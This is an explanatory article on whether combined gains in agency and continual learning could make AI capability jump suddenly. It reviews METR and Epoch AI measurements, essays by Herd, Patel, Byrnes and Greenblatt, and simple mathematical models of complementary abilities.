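# Sudden jumps in AI capability from combined gains in agency and learning: the evidence and what it means for forecasts

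## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability?

Some researchers expect AI capability to jump once systems can both pursue goals on their own and keep learning from what they do. Others expect poor versions of both abilities to come first and improve gradually.

The dispute matters mostly because a sudden jump could leave people with less warning. If capability climbs steadily, a weak version of a dangerous ability appears well before the strong one, which gives companies and governments time to see what goes wrong. After a jump, the strong version may be the first one anybody sees. A jump could also give one party a decisive strategic advantage or make a great deal depend on a single decision to deploy a system, according to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts study of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans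 across the board).

### Language models, agents and learning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. Further training makes it useful for answering questions or writing code. The developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text.

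A scaffold is an ordinary program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code), some memory, and a loop. In each cycle of the loop, the model writes down an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. If someone asks why a website is down, a model without a scaffold lists likely causes, while the same model in a scaffold can read the server's logs, try a fix, and try another if the first fails.

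Agency is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and subgoals without close direction. Learning ability is how well a system gains lasting skill or knowledge from new experience, and how little experience it needs. A spam filter has some learning ability, since it improves whenever its user marks a message as junk and can adapt to a new kind of scam within days. It has no agency, because it only sorts messages and doesn't choose further steps, such as tracing the scammer.

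Agents that run on frozen language models are stronger in agency than in learning. They can complete long tasks, and they can pick up the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase from the text in their context, which researchers call in-context learning. They lose that knowledge when the text is gone, unless something saves it. Continual learning is learning that persists and continues while the system is in use.

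### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance well above the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search for such advances in the history of technology, measures them in years of earlier progress:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{actual gain} - \text{expected gain}}{\text{past gain per year}}$$

Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 10 points a year. Six months after the last record, a new model beats it by 25 points. At the usual rate, the gain would have been 5 points, so 20 points are unexpected. Those 20 points equal two years of progress at that rate, so the jump counts as a two-year discontinuity.

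AI Impacts ignores jumps worth less than ten years of progress at the previous rate, calls those worth ten to a hundred years moderate, and calls anything above that large. It also asks whether the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out the new point as a plausible continuation. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of task AI agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If an agent could handle one-hour tasks, its successor would have to handle tasks of about seventy working years for the jump to count as even moderate. Two years at the same pace is a factor of about eleven, which would be startling from a single release, so for AI it makes sense to look for jumps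 of a year or two.

The formula doesn't work when a quantity starts from zero, because there is no past rate to divide by. AI Impacts sets such firsts aside as common and mostly uninteresting. For example, the first scooter of a given brand is an infinite advance in the number of those scooters. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would also raise some broader quantity that people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right. By this standard, the first AI that really learns on the job would count as a jump only if measures that existed beforehand also jumped.

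### Four things that people call a jump

The invented test can show three of them. It stands at 100 points in year 0.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| One-off rise in level | 100 | 110 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Fast, smooth growth | 100 | 110 | 123 | 140 | 162 | 190 |

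The one-off rise is a discontinuity in the strict sense. The score gains 20 unexpected points in year 2, then grows at its old pace and stays two years ahead of trend. In a slope change, the rate shifts permanently, in this example from 10 points a year to 20. No single result looks extraordinary, but by year 5 the score is 40 points ahead of trend, twice the lead from the one-off rise. AI Impacts found a slope change in European book production, where the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press.

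In the last row, each year's gain is 30% larger than the one before, with no sudden break in the trend. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might look like this. AI Impacts says that such a loop would "not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that with fast enough growth it could feel much like one. The one-off rise would look like the most dramatic of the three in year 2 but the least dramatic by year 5.

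The fourth meaning has no row, because the effect on the world can be abrupt even when the score follows the old trend exactly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An agent might improve from 95% to 99% over several years, and a company might go from not using it at all to using it everywhere within a few months of its passing 98%. The company's staff would reasonably say that AI had jumped. The reverse also happens, when a real technical leap goes unused because nobody has worked out what to do with it.

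### How the scale makes or hides a jump

Suppose that agents released every seven months can handle tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours. Measured in hours, the last agent looks like a sudden jump because it adds 8 hours, more than the previous three steps combined. Progress until then averaged a third of an hour per month, so 8 hours would have taken 24 months at that pace. It took 7, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 17 months. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, the five points lie on a straight line and the discontinuity is zero.

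A logarithmic scale can also create a jump. If agents start at one minute and gain one hour with each release, their progress is a straight line on the raw scale, but on a logarithmic scale it rises by almost six doublings at the first step and then seems to stall.

The size of a jump, measured in years, depends on the shape we assume for the earlier trend. AI Impacts estimated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

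Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no right scale for measuring AI capability. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to models, can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a point near the top of a test may not represent the same amount of ability as a point near the bottom. Lewis notes that if hours of task length were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later, would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

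The choice of scale is a serious problem for claims that AI is improving "exponentially" or "linearly", because smoothly stretching an axis can straighten a gentle curve. It is less of a problem for claims about a break at a particular date, because smooth stretching doesn't remove a sharp corner. However, the measure itself must also be smooth, and the two most important measures here both have weaknesses.

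### How METR builds the time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, rewriting a financial testing tool to run about thirty times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers averaged the successful times. Then each AI agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold, tried every task about eight times. The last step fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

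$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half, so when *t* equals *h* the agent succeeds half the time. With natural logarithms, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

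A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the person in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. The figure also applies only to these kinds of tasks. For work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

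Individual time-horizon estimates are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%. This is reassuring about the trend but somewhat less so about jumps, because a jump is inferred from only one or two points.

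A bigger problem in identifying jumps is that steady progress can look sudden on METR's time-horizon curve. The curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A series of agents that improved at an even pace would appear to jump between 2 and 30 minutes.

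The longest time horizons are difficult to measure because METR ran short of hard tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the newest revision, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. New tasks help, but adding them can itself change the measured trend. The switch to the 1.1 suite alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

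### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

Benchmarks wear out. One that separates today's models is usually too hard for older models, which all score near zero, and within a year or two it is too easy for new ones. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

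$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how sharply that benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same form as METR's, but METR takes difficulty from human working time. Here, a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that together best reproduce the whole table of scores. This works because some models have results on both older and newer benchmarks. Those results show how much harder the newer benchmarks are, so models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score.

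The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues had also found a linear relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the horizon. A steady rise in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon are therefore nearly the same trend on two scales, as Lewis says of the two graphs.

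Lewis's further objection is harder to answer. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. The fit can separate changes in the tests from changes in the models only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption is wrong, a bend in the index may come partly from the tests. The time horizon is measured on a suite built in a similar way, so a bend in both measures is weaker confirmation than a bend in two independent measures would be.

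Epoch AI has found one such bend in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that the ECI rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for the models before them. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon such a change could be detected. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where the pace had not changed.

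## Why might agency and learning together cause a jump?

The reasons for expecting a jump come mostly from essays, very few of which contain measurements. Of the essayists, Seth Herd, who has studied how brains handle complex thought for more than two decades, links agency and learning most closely.

### Understanding as something people do

Herd (2023), in *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, starts with how people check whether they understand something. Someone who has just heard about the platypus might imagine meeting one and notice that they don't know how big it is or whether it still exists. If they picture a giant poisonous swimming animal, it seems odd that nobody has mentioned it before, so one of their assumptions is probably wrong. They can ask a question, or change the assumption and try again.

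Understanding something takes time, so people do it only when they have a reason, and that reason also determines how much understanding is enough. Herd concludes that understanding is goal-directed and therefore involves agency. It also involves learning, because it leaves the person with a better concept. People can apply it to any subject, including their own thinking. An AI that could do the same would find and fix its own weak points, which developers now have to do. Herd suspects that these abilities are hard to build separately, and that AI capability might jump when a system acquires them.

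Agency helps learning because an agent can choose its own experience. For example, an engineer might be looking for a break in a kilometre of cable, where a test at any point shows which side the break is on. If she chooses where to test, she can halve the search area each time and find the break to within a metre in about 10 tests. Someone equally good at interpreting results, but who only receives them from random points, would need about 2,000. Few real problems can be halved so neatly, but choosing what to test still helps.

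Agency and learning need not arrive together. A spam filter learns without agency, and agents built on frozen models pursue goals without lasting learning. Herd accepts that language models use concepts remarkably well without any active process of understanding. He expects developers to add one later and thinks this will be fairly easy. His case for a jump therefore depends mainly on how much that process would improve a model.

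### The agency overhang

An overhang is existing capability that stays unused until someone adds a missing part. In late 2023, Herd argued that language models had an "agency overhang" because they already knew a great deal, but hardly any of the programs meant to turn them into agents worked. Fixing the agents' memory and planning would make much of that knowledge usable at once.

A sceptic asked whether the many attempts to build agents would use up the overhang gradually. When an improvement is worth a lot of money, companies work on it early and sell each small gain, which leaves less for a sudden jump. Herd answered that the attempts had used up none of the overhang because they had basically failed, and that few people were working on better memory or planning. But he conceded that the jump might be less sharp than he had suggested, since an agent might half work before it worked well.

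So far the sceptic looks right about agency. Companies have worked hard on agents since then, and the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled repeatedly. This is weaker evidence about learning, because an agent can get much better at long tasks without retaining anything from one task to the next.

In *Real AGI*, Herd (2024) lists the abilities he thinks an AI needs to combine: reasoning, reflection on its own thinking, autonomy and continual learning. He argues that each is more useful when the others are present. A system that learns can keep the results of a long chain of reasoning instead of working them out again, and can pick up strategies that make its later reasoning quicker. Herd counts four kinds of human learning and estimated that agents at the time had "one and a fraction" of them. The last kind in the table relies on reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour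 that earns a reward.

| Human learning | What it keeps | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Whatever the person is thinking about now | The text in the model's context |
| Episodic memory | Particular events | A searchable store of past text |
| Semantic and habit learning | Facts and routines, through repetition | Changes to the weights from experience during use |
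| Learning from reward | Which actions turned out well | Reinforcement learning that continues during use |

Joining these components might be the hard part. A commenter under *Real AGI* thought it would be much harder than building a language model, and another argued that the connections would themselves have to be learned. Herd had worked on two large projects that joined such components and agreed that it had been a nightmare, but he thought language models would make it easier because they can direct the other components and interpret their output.

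Progress could still be sudden even if the parts are hard to integrate. If they keep improving for years before anyone can combine them, the overhang grows and the eventual jump is bigger.

### Working without outside correction

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, expects a threshold for a different reason. Most AI systems improve when something outside them supplies a right answer or a reward. Without that correction, they can't adapt to a field their training didn't cover. People can, partly because they invent abstractions and work with them. Someone who has defined prime numbers can prove things about them, use the results to define something else, and continue for a long time without running an experiment. Ruthenis calls the general form of this ability universality, and argues that it makes a system self-sustaining, because the system mostly builds on its own ideas rather than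 mostly applying stored rules.

A critic agreed that such a threshold exists, but pointed out that AI development is already full of feedback loops, such as AI helping researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. It isn't clear why the new loop would be much stronger. The critic also noted that the argument was now about a sudden change in the rate of progress rather than a jump in the level of capability, although a large enough change in the rate would have many of the same consequences.

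Ruthenis replied that the new loop would be stronger if existing data already determine the answers to many open scientific questions. An AI could then work them out by thinking, which is faster than experimenting. As evidence, Ruthenis cited protein folding, where AI outperforms the best hand-designed methods. This shows that existing data can contain answers that people have missed. However, those systems trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining, so they had plenty of the outside correction that universality is supposed to replace. Mathematics would be a better example, because proofs don't require experiments.

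### Keeping lessons and sharing them

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, makes an argument about how useful models are to the people who use them. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, but the bigger problem was that they didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with a model, it started to make good suggestions about four paragraphs in, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at their first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

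Once models can learn on the job as people do, Patel expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". Some of the value would come from models retaining what they learn, so that one with six months' experience of a job would be better at it than a new one. The rest would come from pooling lessons across copies. If 10,000 copies each spend a year in a different job and share everything they learn, the model gains 10,000 years of experience in one year. Patel thinks such a model might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without further improvement in its algorithms.

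Yet Patel expects plenty of warning. Companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly, so he thinks they will sell a broken early version of continual learning before anyone builds one that learns as well as people do. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or AGI is not imminent. He doesn't expect runaway gains for the first company to solve continual learning, because the first solution will be partial.

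Even if AI models' ability to learn improves steadily, their value could rise abruptly once teaching one takes less effort than training a new employee.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks existing models can already do much of what Patel wants. For example, Patel could fill a model's context with examples of his own edits. Patel had also complained that a coding agent kept undoing an optimisation because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in the code, as human programmers do. If such workarounds succeed, they make models more valuable now and leave less for continual learning to add later.

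Others replied to Patel directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree and says both are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo described the intermediate stages in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. In it, developers retrain their models on new data every week, and eventually every day, before they find a more elegant method. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was less sure that progress would be so incremental. He thought the lack of continual learning looked like the sort of limitation that lasts until one day somebody discovers a trick to overcome it.

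In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ computer operations in a lifetime. He expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If someone discovered a method that learned as efficiently as the best people do and needed no more computation than a brain, companies could use it to build a vastly superhuman system almost immediately. Greenblatt infers that early methods will either learn less efficiently than people or need more computation than a brain. But this assumes that the first useful version will be a poor one. Someone who expects a jump could accept the same arithmetic and conclude that the jump will be enormous.

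### Byrnes and the sudden new method

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like the human brain, expects an enormous jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI will. A person trying to operate an unfamiliar robot gets much better within hours through practice, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes thinks an AI with this ability would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and zero to two years of calendar time, to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. By his reading, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a system to human level.

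Byrnes expects such a short gap because the new method, unlike language models, would not learn mainly by imitating human writing. Imitation makes language models impressive early on but limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, so it would be worse than a language model for a long time and would attract little attention. By the time it could do something important that language models couldn't, it would have nearly all the necessary parts, and nothing would keep it at the human level.

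In a reply under the post, Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new method to come first. Developers might combine that version with language models, and its gains would then feed into the existing trend. He also expects the new method to work first at a huge scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a large cluster of chips to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

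They also disagreed about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Byrnes's analogy was that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt tried to measure the gap. He placed a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, and estimated that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation. The increase needed is then between

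$$10^{(7.5-2)/4} \approx 24 \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{(7.5-2)/2} \approx 560$$

Greenblatt's own rounder range was 30 to 300 times. Whether that is a lot depends on how much computation the first human-level version needs. The computation used to train leading AI systems has grown a little over fourfold a year, according to Patel. If the first human-level version already needs the world's largest data centres, a further 30- to 300-fold increase would take about two and a half to four years at that pace. If it needs one gaming chip, the same increase means buying 30 to 300 gaming chips. How much computation that first version needs seems to be the most important disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt, but Byrnes's post gives only a guess and refers readers elsewhere for his reasons.

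Byrnes challenged anyone who expects smooth progress to name a bottleneck that allows a system to do impressive things, prevents it from becoming superintelligent, and takes a long time to remove. Greenblatt named computing efficiency. He thinks the first systems to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that researchers would need a long time to close that gap. This is a reasonable answer, but it's an estimate about systems that nobody has built.

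Another commenter argued that evolution can keep only changes that are useful straight away, so the brain must combine many innovations, perhaps 20, that each helped a little. Researchers who discovered these one by one would build gradually better systems, though the commenter admitted that a single innovation might account for most of the benefit. Someone else pointed out that engineers also developed the modern steam engine step by step, but a person who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

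### Do poor versions come first?

Byrnes agrees that poor versions come first. A commenter who had worked in a lab that modelled the brain's cortex hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, because people might take the danger seriously if they could watch a system improve. Byrnes replied that researchers had been working on the algorithm for decades, and that it would remain in a toy-model phase until it was almost superintelligent. So the most common objection to a jump, that poor versions come first, doesn't settle much unless those versions are good enough for people to use and notice.

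This is also why it matters when developers switch to a new method. Suppose the old method scores 100 on some test and gains 10 points a year, while a new one scores 40 and gains 30. The new method catches up after three years, at 130. Developers switch when it is slightly better, so the best available score doesn't jump. This is a slope change, because the score starts to rise three times as fast.

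Suppose instead that the new method gains 600 points a year. It catches up with the old method after about 37 days, still without a leap. But 37 days later it is 60 points ahead, which is six years of progress at the old rate. Anyone who tests new models every few months would call that a jump. So the point about switching rules out a jump only if the new method improves little between tests.

Given the money at stake, somebody would probably have found a far better method by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that potentially lucrative breakthroughs rarely come late, but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to remain research tools, like Google or a software library, so he doubts that they will find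 the new method by themselves. If he is wrong, the world might change a great deal before the method arrives.

### What each side expects to see

Byrnes predicts almost no visible warning from the new kind of AI. It would do no important intellectual work, and few people would have heard of it, until two years or less before superintelligence. Its developers might never release it. Greenblatt expects large investments and growing economic effects first. He counts the investment so far as evidence for his view, but thinks it only about twice as likely under his view as under Byrnes's. Someone who began with even odds should now give a gradual climb a 67% chance, while someone who favoured a jump by 10 to 1 should still favour it by 5 to 1. The evidence may be weaker than that, since Byrnes can say that the money went into language models, which he expects something else to replace.

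Greenblatt estimates about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden advance equal to at least two years of AI progress. He estimates about a 20% chance of such an advance at some point before extreme superintelligence. He gives only about a 3% chance to the most dramatic scenario, in which a small team with a few dozen advanced chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in less than two weeks.

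Herd and Byrnes both expect a jump, but they should disagree about what would happen if someone gave an existing language model a much better way to keep what it learns. Herd should expect a large improvement across many kinds of task, because he thinks the model already has most of what it needs. Byrnes should expect much less, because he thinks the model uses the wrong kind of algorithm. On Greenblatt's view, the first versions would probably help with some jobs, cost a lot to run, and improve with each release.

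## When do two gradual gains combine into a jump?

Herd's claim that agency and learning make each other more useful can be true without any jump. The simplest way to express it is to treat capability as the product of agency, *A*, and learning ability, *L*. Suppose that agency doubles every 12 months and learning ability every 6. After *t* months,

$$C(t) = A(t)\,L(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/12} \cdot 2^{t/6} = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/4}$$

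Capability doubles every four months, which is faster than either ability alone, but the pace stays constant. On a logarithmic scale, two straight lines add up to a steeper straight line. Someone who had measured only capability could have extrapolated it correctly without knowing that it depended on two abilities.

A pure product also implies that an agent with no learning ability has no capability, which is wrong for agents built on frozen models. Multiplying agency by 1 + *L* is more realistic, because an agent without learning then keeps the capability that its agency provides. Suppose agency doubles every year, while *L* starts at 0.01 and quadruples every year. Capability then grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 2.2 in the second, 2.8 in the third, 4.3 in the fourth and 6.3 in the fifth, and the yearly factor approaches 8 after that. Learning improves at the same rate throughout,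 but *L* is too small to make much difference in the first two years. Growth therefore speeds up over several years, and even this version needs something more to produce a sudden jump.

### A missing part

Some tasks need both abilities, and neither can stand in for the other. Output then follows the weaker one:

$$C = \min(A, L)$$

A numerical example illustrates the overhang argument. If agency is at 100 and learning at 10, output is limited to 10, and tripling agency changes nothing. If a new method then raises learning to 80, output immediately rises eightfold. If output had been growing by 50% a year, that jump would equal about five years of progress.

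However, learning itself jumped in this example. If learning instead climbs gradually from 10, output climbs with it until learning catches up with agency, and then output follows agency. Learning must have been growing faster than agency to catch up, so output growth slows at that point. When output depends on the weaker of two smoothly improving abilities, its growth can suddenly slow down but can't suddenly speed up.

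The size of the jump also depends on the next-weakest ability. If the task needs common sense as well, and common sense is at 15, the new learning method raises output from 10 to 15 instead of to 80. The more abilities a task needs, the less likely that improving one of them will raise output much.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave AI agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the brand with that spelling, found nothing because the database listed it as one word, and replied that the shop didn't carry the cards. They had chosen the right tools in the right order but failed because they accepted an odd result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and tried searching by product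 name.

Across all the models, weaker ones mostly failed at using tools and planning, while stronger ones mostly failed at common sense. GPT-5 retrieved the right support tickets but didn't work out that a customer who wants a refund for a package that has already arrived is making a return. The best model, GPT-5.2, still failed about 40% of the tasks. These abilities look like a series of weak links, where fixing one mostly exposes the next. But the links aren't strict. Claude once searched for a customer using an email address it had invented, then recovered by trying other details, so its skill at adapting partly made up for its carelessness with facts. Real tasks probably lie somewhere between the product and the minimum. The study compares models in late 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about how any one ability develops over time.

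### Repairs that create new errors

Gradual gains can cause an abrupt change when they carry a system across a threshold. Suppose an agent is fixing a program, and each repair creates *m* new errors on average. Repairing the first error leaves *m* more, repairing those leaves *m*², and so on. The total number of repairs per original error is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

That is 2 repairs when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the agent makes errors at least as fast as it removes them.

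Agency and learning could both reduce *m*. If each of an agent's repairs creates 1.5 new errors on average, testing every repair before moving on, which takes agency, might prevent 30% of those errors and bring *m* down to 1.05. Remembering what earlier repairs broke, which takes learning, might also prevent 30%. With only one of these improvements, *m* stays above 1. With both, it falls to about 0.74, and each error takes roughly four repairs to fix completely. Here two modest gains together achieve what neither achieves alone, which is much closer to what Herd describes.

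In practice, the threshold would be blurred. Because *m* is an average, an agent can still succeed by luck when *m* is too high. If the number of new errors varies randomly in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution), an agent with an *m* of 1.1 has an 82% chance of completely repairing a program with one error, but only a 2% chance with 20 errors. Agents can therefore complete short jobs well before they reach the threshold, and their success rate changes sharply only on long jobs.

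Cost makes the jump more gradual still. An agent whose *m* falls from 1.01 to 0.99 goes from never finishing to needing 100 repairs per error, which few people would pay for. When *m* reaches 0.9, the cost is a tenth of that. If *m* falls by 0.1 a year, the drop from 0.99 to 0.9 takes most of a year, which is fast but not instantaneous.

The value of *m* also differs between programs. A tidy program might cross the threshold two years before a tangled one. People working on the tangled one would see a sudden change, while a benchmark that averages over hundreds of programs would show steady improvement. So a smooth average is weak evidence against jumps in particular kinds of work.

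### Reliability over many steps

If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and any error ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% at 69 steps. Developers could halve its error rate, give it a way to catch and correct 90% of its errors before they do damage, or do both. The table gives the number of steps it could finish half the time in each case.

| | 1% errors per step | 0.5% errors per step |
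|---|---|---|
| Catches no errors | 69 | 138 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 693 | 1,386 |

Halving the error rate adds 69 steps for an agent that catches none of its errors and 693 for one that catches 90% of them, so the two improvements are clearly complementary. But halving the error rate always doubles the number of steps, and catching 90% of errors always multiplies it by ten. The two effects again multiply, so if both improvements are gradual, the number of steps also grows gradually.

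The combined gain is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, which is about 30 months of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The agent jumps ahead by the full 30 months only if both improvements arrive in one release. If the error rate takes seven months to halve, and the ability to catch errors then improves steadily over 23 months, the agent can reach the same point without leaving the trend. If only error-catching improved suddenly, the jump would be just under two years.

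Steady progress in catching errors could look like acceleration. Raising the share of errors caught from 0% to 50% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete, as does raising it from 80% to 90% or from 90% to 95%. An agent whose share rose by ten percentage points a year would seem to make little progress for years and then a great deal.

Real agents behave a little like this one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modeled agents as having a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This model fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the agent's time horizon at every level of reliability, which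 would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace.

Ord took the result as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. If people manage this by correcting their errors, agents that learned to do the same might gain a lot. Agents seem to have been learning this gradually. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and saw that older models tended to repeat failed actions, while newer models adapted to mistakes much more. The time horizon followed a fairly steady trend over those years.

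In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve can't show this because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. The average success rate is 46% at 100 steps and 41% at 200. If every task had the same constant error rate, a 46% success rate at 100 steps would fall to 21% at 200. The agent's error rate therefore seems to fall as it works, although it never changes within a task. Zhao finds that METR's fitted curves are compatible with a constant failure rate whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for the agents that Kwa and colleagues tested. The curves are equally compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task.

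Two findings in Zhao's paper suggest the arithmetic in the table is too simple. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists the models had to work through seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. An agent that can do 69 steps half the time may therefore complete 138 steps less than a quarter of the time.

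Zhao also cites Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, which found that when an agent tried the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So failure often depends more on whether an agent has what a particular task needs than on bad luck. That favours the missing-part model over the reliability model, and it means that one new ability might let agents complete many new tasks at once.

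The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance at all. The agent that can finish 69 steps half the time has a 99% chance of finishing one step. After both improvements, it has a 99% chance of finishing 20. The gain is 20-fold by either standard, but only the improved agent would be of much use to someone who needs 99% success.

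### Splitting up long projects

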